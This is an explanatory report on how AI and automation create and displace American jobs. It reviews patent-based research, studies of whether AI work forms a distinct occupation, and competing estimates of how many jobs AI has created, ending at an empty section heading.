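They compared each patent with two descriptions of every occupation. The first was the list of its tasks in the official dictionary of occupations. A patent whose text resembles those tasks probably describes a machine that could do them. For example, the 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus" matches the tasks of mail handlers. The second was the occupation's list of job titles in the census index, which they used to represent what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening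 and repairing fingernails matches job titles in beauty care, and gives those workers something new to sell.

They compared the texts by turning each one into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. A patent can count as both augmenting and automating. A system for storing confidential information, for example, is augmenting for computer scientists and automating for billing clerks.

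Occupations with many augmenting patents usually have many automating ones as well, with a correlation of 0.74 since 1980. When an occupation has 10% more augmenting patents, new titles appear in it about 2% faster over a decade. Automating patents make no clear difference to how fast new titles appear once the augmenting ones are taken into account.

Over a decade, 10% more augmenting patents raise an occupation's employment by 0.36%, while 10% more automating patents reduce it by 0.42%. The wage bill, adjusted for changes in who does the work, rises by 0.44% with the augmenting patents and falls by 0.39% with the automating ones. Because augmenting patents raise the wage bill slightly more than employment, they seem to raise pay a little too.

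A growing occupation might attract inventors, so job growth could cause patenting rather than result from it. To guard against this, Autor and colleagues used only the part of patenting that followed from breakthroughs about two decades earlier. They defined a breakthrough as a patent that differs from those before it and resembles those after it. Inventors could not have timed these breakthroughs to suit the job market 20 years later, so the researchers interpret the estimates as effects of the inventions.

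Even so, the estimates can't show whether technology as a whole created more jobs than it removed. They compare occupations within the same industry and period, so they show only which occupations gained relative to others. They leave out any effect an invention had on the size of the industry as a whole.

The balance between job gains and losses may also have worsened. The boost to employment from 10% more augmenting patents fell from 0.52% per decade in 1940–1980 to 0.28% in 1980–2018, while the loss from 10% more automating patents grew from 0.28% to 0.51%. The 1940–1980 estimates are imprecise, and the loss in that period could be zero. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to settle whether automation has sped up.

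### New work without new inventions

Some new work appears simply because customers want more of something. Autor and colleagues found that occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new job titles than other occupations, though they had not lagged in the previous two decades. New titles appeared faster where changes in the age of the population increased demand. Demand helps explain the new titles for waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, since inventions have done little to change their work.

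Government spending can have the same effect. During the Second World War, the federal government paid for large factories in some counties but not others. Autor and colleagues compared counties that got a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. There was no gap between them in the share of workers in new work in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher in manufacturing. Almost all the extra new work was linked to technology, and much of it seems to have gone to people who already lived there.

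### Has new work kept up with automation?

In their 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, without using job titles, how much displacement and reinstatement changed the demand for labor each year in the American private sector. The wage bill in the table is total pay divided by the population.

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
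| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47 | 0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, displacement and reinstatement canceled out, and pay grew about as fast as productivity. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and over 30 years the difference reduced the demand for labor by about 10%. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30%.

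Slower productivity growth, however, held back pay more than the shortage of new tasks did. Annual growth of the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points of that, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement for 0.34.

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the effect of new tasks from changes in the labor share, without observing the tasks themselves. For each of several dozen industries, they calculate how much the labor share should have changed as wages and the cost of machinery changed, and attribute the rest of the change to tasks. They count a negative remainder over a five-year period as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

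If automation cuts an industry's labor share by 3% over five years and new tasks raise it by 2%, the method records 1% of displacement and no reinstatement. Both effects are therefore probably larger than the table shows, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge. A bigger worry is that the method also counts anything else that raises an industry's labor share, such as a stronger union or thinner profit margins, as new tasks. Likewise, it counts some of the effect of higher profit margins as automation.

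The patent estimates also suggest that automation has grown relative to new work since the 1980s. They come from quite different data, which makes the finding more believable. But neither method measures new tasks directly, and the period 1987–2017 includes only the first years of predictive machine learning.

### What these methods can't show about AI

The latest edition of the index, from 2018, lists "Artificial intelligence specialist" under computer scientists and systems analysts, but it predates ChatGPT by four years. If someone wrote "AI engineer" on a survey form in 2023, the matching program had to pair the answer with an older title, probably one of the many for other engineers. The program would then count someone whose job hardly existed in 2018 as doing old work, or new work from an earlier period.

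An updated index might not show much at first either. In 1940, 2.6% of workers had job titles that had first appeared during the previous decade, counting new titles of every kind. So even if AI is an important technology, one would expect only a small fraction of Americans to have AI-related titles a few years after ChatGPT.

Autor and colleagues suggest searching the written answers for job descriptions that are becoming more common, which would be faster than waiting for the Bureau to add them to its index. But recent answers are confidential, and researchers can read them only in secure federal data centers. So far, most of the evidence on AI jobs comes from job postings and online profiles.

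## Is AI work becoming an occupation of its own?

American employers advertise for AI engineers, and many people call themselves AI engineers, but the federal government does not list any AI occupation. Its list may be out of date, or the people with these titles may mostly be programmers and analysts doing a changed version of their old jobs. Two 2026 studies of this question, one using résumés and the other job postings, reached different answers.

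### How data scientists got a code

Companies began using the title "data scientist" in the late 2000s. The federal list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), had no code for data scientists, so government statisticians put them under older occupations or in catch-all categories. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is responsible for the SOC, asked for public comments on a revision in May 2014 and again in July 2016. The revised list, known as the 2018 SOC, appeared in November 2017 in OMB's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017) and gave data scientists their own code, 15-2051. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first published a separate count of them for May 2021.

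A committee of federal agencies, chaired by BLS, recommends changes to the list of occupations, and OMB decides. They classify workers by what they do, whatever their job title. A "coronary care unit staff nurse", for example, counts as a registered nurse. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer who spends the day writing ordinary software would count as a software developer.

BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* sets out the evidence the committee wants from anyone who proposes a new occupation, including the duties all the workers share, how the work differs from that of listed occupations, roughly how many workers there are, how they train, and what licenses, tools and professional associations they have. The number of people who write in to support a proposal makes no difference.

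Even a distinct kind of work gets a code only if BLS or the Census Bureau can count the people who do it. There is no minimum size, and a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or places may be easier to find in a survey than a larger one spread thinly across the economy. Household surveys also collect only a brief description of each person's duties, and the staff who assign the codes usually can't go back and ask for more.

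AI work is hard to classify as a separate occupation because the people doing it are scattered across industries, and a few words on a survey form may not distinguish an AI engineer from any other software engineer. Until an occupation gets its own code, workers who fit nowhere else go, under the rules, into a category such as "Computer Occupations, All Other".

### Where the official lists stand now

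The next revision of the Standard Occupational Classification is due to take effect in 2028. OMB began the revision on June 12, 2024, with its *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024). OMB especially wanted comments on certain topics, including care workers and emergency dispatchers. No AI job was among them, although anyone could propose one.

According to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*, the committee was to review the comments and do its own research through 2025. OMB would then publish its recommendations for a second round of comments, on a date not yet set, and issue the final list in 2027. In April 2026, BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification* page still described the committee as reviewing the first round. After 2028, OMB plans to consider revisions only every ten years, so a job that is left off this list may have to wait until 2038.

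O\*NET uses the SOC's occupations and divides some of them further. Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, notes that O\*NET last expanded its technology occupations in 2019. When Rawat searched O\*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026, the 20 results included aerospace engineers, civil engineers and entertainers. A search for "AI safety researcher" returned a related occupation, computer and information research scientists, but also animal breeders and proofreaders. Some of these results reflect how the search tool works more than what the list contains, but no entry described either job.

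The slowness is partly deliberate. Agencies can only tell whether an occupation is growing if they keep the same categories for years, and in the 2018 revision OMB made continuity one of the list's formal principles. Adding prompt engineers in 2023 would have meant assuming that a title a few months old would last. BLS has been quicker to describe how AI might affect occupations already on the list, and in August 2026 it began sorting them by AI exposure (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

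### What résumés show

*NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) proposes a way to detect an occupation before it has an official code. It defines an occupation as a shared vocabulary and a group of similar people that reinforce each other. Web developers, for example, tend to learn the same tools, so the names of those tools appear together on their résumés. People who share those words also resemble one another in their other skills. Nordfors looked for the same pattern among AI workers in 8.2 million US résumés written between August 2022 and January 2026.

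The vocabulary test starts with 364 terms used in technology work. For each pair of terms, Nordfors measured how often both appeared on the same résumé, then shuffled each term at random among the résumés 200 times to estimate how often this would happen by chance. Nordfors treated two terms as linked if they appeared together clearly more often than that. In the second half of 2025, 86% of the possible pairs among 22 AI terms were linked (199 of 231), compared with 41% of all pairs.

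In late 2022, AI terms were no more closely linked than other terms. The number of linked pairs jumped from 39 in December 2023 to 89 in January 2024, and Nordfors dates the formation of a professional AI vocabulary to that month.

The test for people works the same way with the roles reversed. Two résumés are linked if they are more alike than expected by chance, and a real occupational group should have more of these links than other technology workers do. Nordfors then deleted the AI terms and checked whether the résumés that had contained them still resembled one another. In the table, a value of 1 means the group is no more closely linked than the comparison group.

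| Half-year | AI terms | People who mention AI, with AI terms deleted | People who use technical AI terms, with AI terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.76 |
| Early 2023 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.31 |
| Late 2023 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 1.74 |
| Early 2024 | 2.07 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Late 2024 | 2.08 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Early 2025 | 2.14 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Late 2025 | 2.08 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Before ChatGPT, most people who mentioned AI were machine learning and data science specialists, and they had a lot in common even without the AI terms. Then business analysts, project managers and marketers began mentioning it too, and the resemblance disappeared within months. People who used technical terms, such as "llm" (large language model) or "langchain" (a programming toolkit), stayed alike for longer. Their number in the samples grew from 229 to 1,686 as data engineers and other technology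 workers picked up the tools. By 2025, AI work had a vocabulary of its own, but the people who used it no longer had much in common beyond AI.

Nordfors also deleted the general and technical terms separately. Deleting seven general ones, including "ai", "chatgpt" and "chatbot", eliminated the resemblance among people who mention AI, while deleting the 15 technical ones did not weaken it at all. So these people resemble each other largely because they write "AI" on their résumés.

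Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations, although the vocabulary exists for a possible AI occupation. This fits earlier research at Georgetown University, which mapped AI work to 54 existing occupation codes.

The finding about the vocabulary is more secure than the one about the people. In the second half of 2025, an algorithm sorted the sampled résumés into seven groups, and only web developers clearly passed the test for people, scoring 1.12 with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.21. The AI group scored 0.94, with an upper limit just below 1. The other five groups, including business intelligence analysts and DevOps engineers (who automate the running of software), gave no clear result. Because the test couldn't confirm that DevOps engineers are an occupation, its failure to find an AI occupation is weak evidence that there isn't one.

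The deletion step is also hard to interpret. The definition requires that a vocabulary hold a group together, so deleting the vocabulary should break up the group. Nordfors says so at one point, but elsewhere treats a group that survives the deletion as the real occupation. Nordfors also does not report deleting web developers' vocabulary from their résumés, so the AI results cannot be compared with those for an established occupation.

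Each half-yearly test used only 15,000 of the 8.2 million résumés, 105,000 in all, drawn from those that mentioned AI or information technology. Nordfors acknowledges that this is too few to judge small groups of specialists. The résumés come from the résumé-building tools of BOLD, the company Nordfors works for, so they leave out people who never use such tools, perhaps including many researchers and start-up founders. If BOLD's software began suggesting new AI phrases in January 2024, that would also make a new vocabulary seem to appear suddenly. Nordfors does not discuss this possibility.

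### What job postings show

Rawat, an independent researcher, analyzed 84,988 English-language job postings from public job sites, from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. A program grouped each quarter's postings into clusters of at least 30 with similar job descriptions. Between 13% and 16% of the postings fitted no cluster. Researchers usually discard such postings, but Rawat argues that some are the first signs of new occupations, which can't form a cluster yet because few employers advertise them.

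Among the leftovers, Rawat found 412 small groups of at least five similar postings, and 87 of them (21%) later grew into stable clusters. To predict which would, Rawat gave each group a score between 0 and 1. The score was higher if the postings were alike, differed from existing clusters and required skills that O\*NET rarely lists. It also rose if the number of postings was growing and if postings on different job sites described the work in the same way. High-scoring groups became clusters after 1.4 quarters on average, and low-scoring ones after 4.1.

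Rawat also had a panel judge whether 120 of the groups were real emerging occupations. The panel accepted 77% of those that scored above 0.75. Rawat compares this with a base rate of 21%, but that is the share of all groups that later became clusters, which the panel was not judging. A fair comparison would use the share of low-scoring groups that the panel accepted.

The four highest-scoring groups in the third quarter of 2024 were prompt engineers, AI safety researchers, foundation model engineers (who build large general-purpose models) and agent systems engineers. Rawat reports that all four had formed stable clusters by early 2025, but the paper's data end in the third quarter of 2024. Each group had 63 to 118 postings by then, well over the minimum of 30, so a shortage of similar postings can't fully explain why they had not yet formed clusters.

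Of the high-scoring groups, 19% never became clusters. Some of these false alarms came from how employers named jobs. "AI solutions architect" scored 0.78 in the third quarter of 2023, but almost all its postings came from one large cloud company, and the title did not spread. Rawat found five groups of this kind. In two others, the postings used fashionable terms for duties that machine learning engineers already had. Three more, including "AI content moderator", were short-lived bursts of gig work.

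A new cluster doesn't necessarily mean a new occupation, either. Rawat's quarterly sample grew from 8,114 postings to 15,368, partly because Rawat added job sites, while the minimum for a cluster stayed at 30 postings. A job with 16 postings in the first quarter would have reached 30 in the last without becoming any more common. As a check, Rawat applied the score to three roles that are now well established, and the score flagged each one two or three quarters before the role formed a cluster. But data engineers, one of the three, did not form a cluster until the third quarter of 2023, after employers had been hiring them for years.

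### Job titles that mention AI

Figures on AI job titles usually come from the job site Indeed. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, reported in 2026 that 822 US job titles mentioned AI in the first quarter of that year, up from 264 in the first quarter of 2022. Press reports have described this as a count of titles that refer to AI, which makes it sound like there are 822 kinds of AI job.

Indeed counts its own standard job titles, each of which covers many differently worded postings. It includes a title if at least five postings under it have "AI" in the employer's own heading. If five out of thousands of postings for real estate agents have "AI" in the heading, "real estate agent" counts as one of the 822 titles, just as "AI engineer" does. The 822 titles made up 8.3% of all standard titles with at least five postings, compared with 2.6% in 2022.

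The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. The count fell to 159 in early 2023 before it rose, so it has tripled since 2022 but quintupled since 2023. The 2022 figure is a better baseline because it dates from before ChatGPT.

About 63% of the titles are outside technology, and Indeed acknowledges that many are decades-old jobs. One of its examples is "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)", a physical therapist whose employer uses AI to write up notes. Employers may also add "AI" to a title because they think it makes them look innovative. The count is good evidence that AI has spread into how employers describe ordinary jobs, and perhaps into the tasks those jobs involve, but it doesn't measure how many new occupations there are.

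Some of the titles describe work that would hardly exist without AI, such as recording speech or reviewing answers to train models, or teaching colleagues to use AI tools. But even these titles are a poor guide to occupations. LinkedIn told the Washington Post that a single technology role may appear under more than 40 titles, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *As AI reshapes the job market, here are 16 roles*.

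### What became of the prompt engineer

The title "prompt engineer" became famous in 2023 for six-figure salaries and has been the usual example of a job that AI created. Reports conflict on what has happened to the role. According to the Daily Herald, LinkedIn says it has only become more popular. But *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that employers increasingly treat prompt engineering as one skill within a broader AI job. Neither article gives the number of job postings.

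Both may be right, because the work behind the title has changed. Adobe recently advertised for a prompt engineer with experience developing AI or machine learning products to design and test AI agents. That is closer to software engineering than to writing prompts for a chatbot. Rawat's 118 prompt engineer postings made up less than 1% of that quarter's sample, and the true share was probably lower because two of the six sources were specialist technology job boards. Employers still use the title, but there is no good evidence that prompt engineering is a large or separate occupation.

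### Why the two studies disagree

Rawat studied job advertisements, while Nordfors studied the people who might do the work. Employers can agree on what they want from an agent systems engineer long before these engineers form a distinct group. They then fill the posts with software developers, data scientists and others whose résumés still look quite different from one another. Rawat would see a new occupation here, while Nordfors would see AI spreading through existing ones.

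Nordfors sets a demanding standard for a young occupation. Early data scientists, who came from statistics, physics, programming and other fields, would probably also have failed the test for people, yet data scientists now have their own occupational code. Nordfors suggests that a widely used title such as "AI engineer" could help create the missing group by giving people who already share a vocabulary a common identity.

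The two studies also differ in scope. Nordfors tested whether AI workers as a whole form one occupation, while Rawat looked for narrow roles and found several. A few thousand foundation model engineers could be a distinct occupation even if the much larger group of people who mention AI is not. Rawat's postings end in 2024, when Nordfors's technical specialists still had something in common, although less than before.

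Data engineers, who build the systems that store and move a company's data, are the clearest example of why the definitions matter. Rawat treats them as an established occupation. Nordfors concludes that they are not one, because their vocabulary never becomes distinct from that of business analysts, and O\*NET spreads the title over three different occupations. Rawat and Nordfors disagree about a job that employers have advertised for years, so they were unlikely to agree about AI work.

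Neither researcher has an obvious stake in the answer, so their affiliations don't explain the disagreement. But both work alone, and their studies are small for the claims they make. Rawat's is also weaker evidence about the United States, because the postings are in English but not necessarily American. For now, the safest conclusion is that AI work has its own vocabulary and a few recognizable roles, but nobody has shown that the people in those roles form a profession.

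Following people from job to job would be a better test than either study. If most people who leave an AI engineering job take another one elsewhere, employers and workers are treating it as an occupation, whereas if most return to ordinary software development, it was an assignment. Résumés contain job histories, so BOLD or LinkedIn could check this with data they already have. It would also help to run Nordfors's test on each of Rawat's four roles separately, with samples large enough for the method to detect DevOps engineers first.

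## How many American jobs exist because of AI?

There is no official count, because the government's list of occupations has no AI category. Researchers and companies have made their own estimates, which range from about 500,000 jobs to nearly 28 million. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Some add up job advertisements, some estimate the number of people in certain roles, and some measure how far employment in an industry has risen above its expected level.

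### LinkedIn's 1.3 million

The most quoted figure is 1.3 million new AI jobs, from LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026). It covers the whole world between 2023 and 2025 and is the sum of five roles in LinkedIn's chart: data annotator, AI forensic analyst, head of AI, AI engineer, and forward-deployed engineer or product manager. Annotators, who label the data that AI models learn from, account for 774,000, or 59%. The other four roles total 533,000, and the smallest has 9,000.

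LinkedIn calls these "highly skilled jobs", which is odd because most of them are annotation jobs, and annotators' typical advertised pay in the United States is less than a quarter of what AI labs offer their technical staff. LinkedIn also writes that annotators, AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers did not exist five years ago, but in the article that the Daily Herald reprinted, it said that data annotation had been around for decades and AI engineers for years. Much of the 1.3 million is therefore growth in an older kind of work, though judging a chatbot's answers is a newer task than tagging photographs.

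LinkedIn doesn't explain how it reached the total. Its text refers to "at least 1.3 million AI-related job opportunities", which sounds like vacancies, but its chart is headed "new jobs". The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, wrote in the World Economic Forum article *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* that the global economy had added that many jobs. PYMNTS then credited AI investment with supporting 1.3 million positions. LinkedIn also has a commercial interest, since the same document recommends its hiring products to employers who need AI staff.

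### The American 640,000

News outlets have described LinkedIn's separate figure for the United States as either job postings or jobs. According to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*, LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings between 2023 and 2025, including 75,000 for AI engineers. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Human Progress, wrote that AI "created 640,000 jobs". The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026, also refers to 640,000 new jobs.

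The Journal reports that LinkedIn analyzed job posting data, so 640,000 is almost certainly a count of advertisements, not of people hired. LinkedIn could have counted people, because its members list their jobs on their profiles, and it already uses profiles to rank the fastest-growing job titles.

LinkedIn's figures are also hard to reconcile. According to its global report, the number of AI engineers has grown 13-fold since 2023. The Economist, also citing LinkedIn, reports that postings for AI engineers, heads of AI and directors of AI have roughly doubled since 2023–24. The figures may differ in country, starting date or whether they count people or postings, but LinkedIn has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell.

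The global mix of roles doesn't seem to apply to the United States either. According to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), women were 26% of the people US employers hired into AI roles in 2025, and about half of the new annotators. If annotators had been 59% of those hires, as they are in the global total, women would have made up at least 29% even if men had taken every other AI job. Annotators must therefore be a smaller share of the American total, unless LinkedIn used a different list of AI roles. If women got 18% of the other jobs, which is their share of technical staff at AI labs, annotators were about a quarter of American hires.

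### What people in these roles do

Annotators sort and tag the raw data used to train AI models, and they grade the models' answers. Some employers want them to know a programming language such as Python.

AI engineers build products on top of models, then test and update them. In the United States, the technology industry hires the most of them, followed by finance, but retailers recruit them too. Best Buy recently advertised for an AI engineer with a degree in computer science or a related field and experience in machine learning, data engineering or software development.

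Forward-deployed engineers adapt an AI company's product to a particular customer's business. LinkedIn reports 42-fold growth in this role since 2023, the fastest in its chart, but that growth mainly reflects how few there were at the start. A head of AI decides what a company should do with the technology, though the title covers quite different jobs. At the software company Workday, for example, the head of agentic AI runs a line of products.

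Many AI labs give the people who build their models the vague title "member of technical staff". Axios describes the work as a mix of advanced research and software engineering. A search for job titles that contain "AI" will miss these workers.

Large companies are also creating more specialized roles. At Salesforce, an AI conversation designer writes the language and shapes the personality of AI tools that talk to customers. The accounting firm KPMG plans to appoint agent operations managers to oversee AI agents day to day and deal with their failures. Mark Muro of Brookings expects some of these titles to prove dead ends and others to become larger than people expect. A count of jobs doesn't depend on whether any of these roles becomes an occupation.

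### Georgetown's half a million

The best-documented count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026). The count includes only people who help build AI systems. It leaves out people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose work AI might change.

Experts sorted 1,023 American job postings from Lightcast by hand, according to the duties described. They counted a job if it clearly contributed to the technical development of an AI system. If the contribution was doubtful, they counted the job only if it clearly required specialized AI skills. They found 230 AI development jobs.

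Sorting hundreds of millions of postings this way was impossible, so Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rules of thumb. Some were based on wording. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" suggested an AI development job, while the title "attorney" suggested some other kind of job. Others used a language model to judge, for instance, whether a business analyst would help to develop an AI product or merely build dashboards. Rathinam and Kinoshita used software to combine the results into provisional labels for 50,000 postings. They then used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and ran it on all 484.6 million postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

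The classifier found 1.6 million AI development postings over the 16 years, including 331,445 in 2025, about 0.8% of all postings that year. Job titles did not reliably identify these postings. The classifier classified 94% of postings for machine learning engineers as AI development, but only 66% for AI engineers and 52% for data scientists. It rejected one posting for a generative AI engineer because the main duty was to teach clients about AI development.

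Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the classifier on 108 postings they had labeled by hand. Its reported accuracy rates imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted seven of the 63 others. This is a good result, but AI development jobs were far more common in the test than among all postings. Around 41 million postings in 2025 were for other kinds of work. If the classifier wrongly accepted just one in 500 of them, about 80,000 of the 331,445 would be mistakes. A test with 63 such postings is much too small to detect an error rate that low.

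Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers from job postings by assuming that AI development jobs make up the same share of an occupation's workers as of its postings. If half the postings for data scientists are AI development jobs, they count half of all data scientists as AI developers. Adding up the occupations gives about 519,000 workers in March 2026, or 0.3% of American employment. CSET's earlier method, which counted everyone in a list of occupations related to AI, gives nearly 28 million from the same data, more than 50 times as many.

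Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this assumption for AI roles. It could be quite inaccurate, because when a kind of work is growing fast, its share of job advertisements is larger than its share of the workforce. Suppose a bank has 100 software developers, none of whom work on AI, and it advertises ten more jobs, five of them in AI. Half its advertisements are for AI work, but once it has filled the jobs, only five of its 110 developers work on AI. On the other hand, postings don't count developers whose managers move them to AI projects. It isn't clear which error is larger.

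Even an exact count would include data scientists who were building predictive models years before ChatGPT, so it would not show how many jobs AI has created since ChatGPT's release.

### Levanon's one million

Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, used a broader definition in a preliminary estimate that The Economist reports. His estimate covers jobs that would not exist without AI, meaning AI-specific roles at any company plus jobs at firms whose whole business is AI. He identified them in a database of career histories that come mostly from LinkedIn.

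The definition explains much of the difference from CSET's figure. Many people, such as salespeople at AI start-ups, wouldn't have their jobs without AI but don't develop AI systems. At companies that train large general-purpose models, LinkedIn classifies only 28% of the workforce as AI talent.

Levanon estimates that roughly 1% of professional jobs exist because of AI, rising to 4–5% in computer occupations and the life sciences, where researchers use AI to look for new drugs. The Economist equates the 1% with about one million jobs. That would require about 100 million Americans to have professional jobs, which is more than half of everyone employed. Either the category is very broad or the figures were rounded generously. With a narrower category, 1% would mean several hundred thousand jobs.

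### Data centers and power

AI also depends on data centers, which people have to build, cool and power. Official statistics don't record whether an electrician is wiring a data center or a hospital, so economists look at the industries that do this work and estimate how many more people they employ than one would otherwise expect.

One such estimate, from Goldman Sachs, is 319,000 jobs above the construction trend. It covers electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and companies that put up utility and commercial buildings (Lichtenberg 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*).

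The estimated number of jobs created by the data center boom depends on the trend used for comparison. Suppose the data center trades employed 2 million people in 2022 and employ 2.3 million now. If construction in general grew by 5% over that time, the trend would put these trades at 2.1 million jobs, so 200,000 jobs are above it. If construction in general did not grow at all, 300,000 jobs are above the trend, even though these trades employ the same number of people in both cases. A slump in house building can therefore make the data center boom look larger.

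Goldman Sachs's estimate was 216,000 jobs in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published in March, and 212,000 at the start of June, when its economists thought the number was rising by about 9,000 a month. At that pace it would have reached roughly 266,000 by December. Faster hiring, weaker construction elsewhere or revisions to the official data could each account for the remaining 53,000 in the December estimate.

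The Economist's estimate is almost the same, at about 320,000 jobs. It starts in 2023, covers five industries that include equipment manufacturers as well as electrical contractors, and uses broader trends in both construction and manufacturing for comparison. Because the two methods differ so much, the close match is partly a coincidence. Goldman Sachs's June estimate, 212,000, was about a third lower than The Economist's.

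Not all of these jobs exist because of AI, The Economist points out, since the same industries also upgrade the power grid and build other factories. Workers are also in short supply. When an economist from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association visited a transformer factory and asked the chief executive what she needed most, she asked him to come and run one of the production lines. If data center builders hire electricians away from other projects, the gap between the data center trades and the rest of construction widens by more than the number of people who changed jobs, because each move adds a worker to one group and removes one from the other. The country has no more jobs than before.

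Still, spending on data center construction is running at more than $75 billion a year, nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data. In November 2026, when total American payrolls shrank, specialty contractors working on buildings other than homes added 8,800 jobs, Lichtenberg reports.

The American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, forecasts that the data center boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs running the sites. The 4.7 million is far above Goldman Sachs's 319,000 because it adds up jobs over the whole boom. If each job lasted a year and construction continued for ten years, about 470,000 people would be working at any one time.

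The permanent staff look after servers, cooling equipment and security. LinkedIn counts data center jobs differently from the construction estimates and gets larger numbers. It found more than 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in about a year and, according to The Economist, nearly half a million in the United States between 2023 and 2025. These totals include jobs away from the sites, and many of the people counted may never work in a data center. Technicians made up 12% of the people hired worldwide and data center engineers 9%, but the hires also included software engineers and data specialists.

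An analyst at Goldman Sachs estimates that the United States will need about 500,000 net new workers by 2030 to meet growing demand for electricity. These jobs shouldn't be included in a count of existing AI jobs, because the figure is a forecast and data centers are only one source of the demand.

### The Economist's one million

The Economist estimates that AI has created around one million American jobs. It describes three sources of new jobs but gives numbers for only two, infrastructure (320,000) and professional occupations (730,000). These add up to 1.05 million, which is presumably how it arrived at the total.

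The 730,000 figure is also a gap between actual employment and a trend. The Economist compared growth since 2022 in the occupations closest to the AI boom (engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists) with growth in professional employment overall. If companies used AI to replace writers and financial analysts, professional employment overall would grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate even if companies hired no more engineers. Computer occupations may also have been growing faster than other professions before 2022, in which case part of the gap is not due to generative AI.

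The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create every job in either group, but the total of one million seems to include all of them, so it probably overstates how many jobs AI created in these two groups.

The third source is the extra demand that may follow when AI makes a service cheaper. As evidence, The Economist reports that employment rose by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market research analysts between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 2.5% nationally. People had expected AI to hurt both occupations, but law firms may have had more work for other reasons. The Economist doesn't estimate how many jobs the extra demand may have created.

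Levanon's and The Economist's estimates of a million jobs don't confirm each other, because Levanon's consists entirely of professional jobs, while nearly a third of The Economist's is in construction and manufacturing.

### Which figures can be added together

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Period | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.3 million | New jobs or "job opportunities" in five AI roles | 2023–2025 | World |
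| LinkedIn, reported by CBS News | 639,000 | AI-related job postings | 2023–2025 | US |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | 331,445 | AI development postings | 2025 | US |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | 519,000 | AI development workers, estimated from postings | March 2026 | US |
| Levanon, reported by The Economist | About 1 million | Professional jobs that would not exist without AI | Reported September 2026 | US |
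| LinkedIn | Over 600,000 | Net new data center jobs, on and off site | About one year to late 2025 | World |
| LinkedIn, reported by The Economist | Nearly 500,000 | New data center jobs | 2023–2025 | US |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Lichtenberg | 319,000 | Construction jobs above trend | 2022 to late 2026 | US |
| The Economist | 320,000 | Construction and manufacturing jobs above trend | 2023 to mid-2026 | US |
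| The Economist | 730,000 | Jobs above trend in selected professions | 2022 to mid-2026 | US |

Most of these estimates overlap. A machine learning engineer who started a new job in 2025 could account for one of LinkedIn's postings and one of CSET's, and could also be among CSET's 519,000 workers, Levanon's million and The Economist's 730,000. Adding any of these figures together would count some people more than once. Adding the two infrastructure estimates would also count many of the same electricians twice. LinkedIn's data center jobs probably overlap with both the professional and the infrastructure figures, to an unknown extent.

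The professional and construction counts can be roughly added together because few people appear in both. Adding Goldman Sachs's 319,000 to CSET's 519,000 gives about 840,000 people who build AI systems or the facilities that house them. This total leaves out the sales staff of AI companies, most heads of AI and perhaps many annotators, who are a borderline case under CSET's definition. Using Levanon's estimate instead gives about 1.3 million, which matches LinkedIn's global figure by coincidence.

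Each total adds the number of jobs at one date to a gap from a trend, so it gives only a sense of scale. The smaller total is about 0.5% of American employment and the larger about 0.8%. Much of each total consists of jobs that would have existed in some other form without AI, or that will end when the data centers are finished.

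## Are existing jobs gaining new tasks?

Some existing jobs are gaining new tasks, but it is hard to say how many. Among employed Americans who use AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, about a fifth say they have started doing new tasks because of it. Many of those tasks are new only to the person doing them, and others consist of checking what the AI produced. Job advertisements have also changed, but that is weaker evidence because employers can rewrite a job description without adding new tasks.

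### Why old titles hide new work

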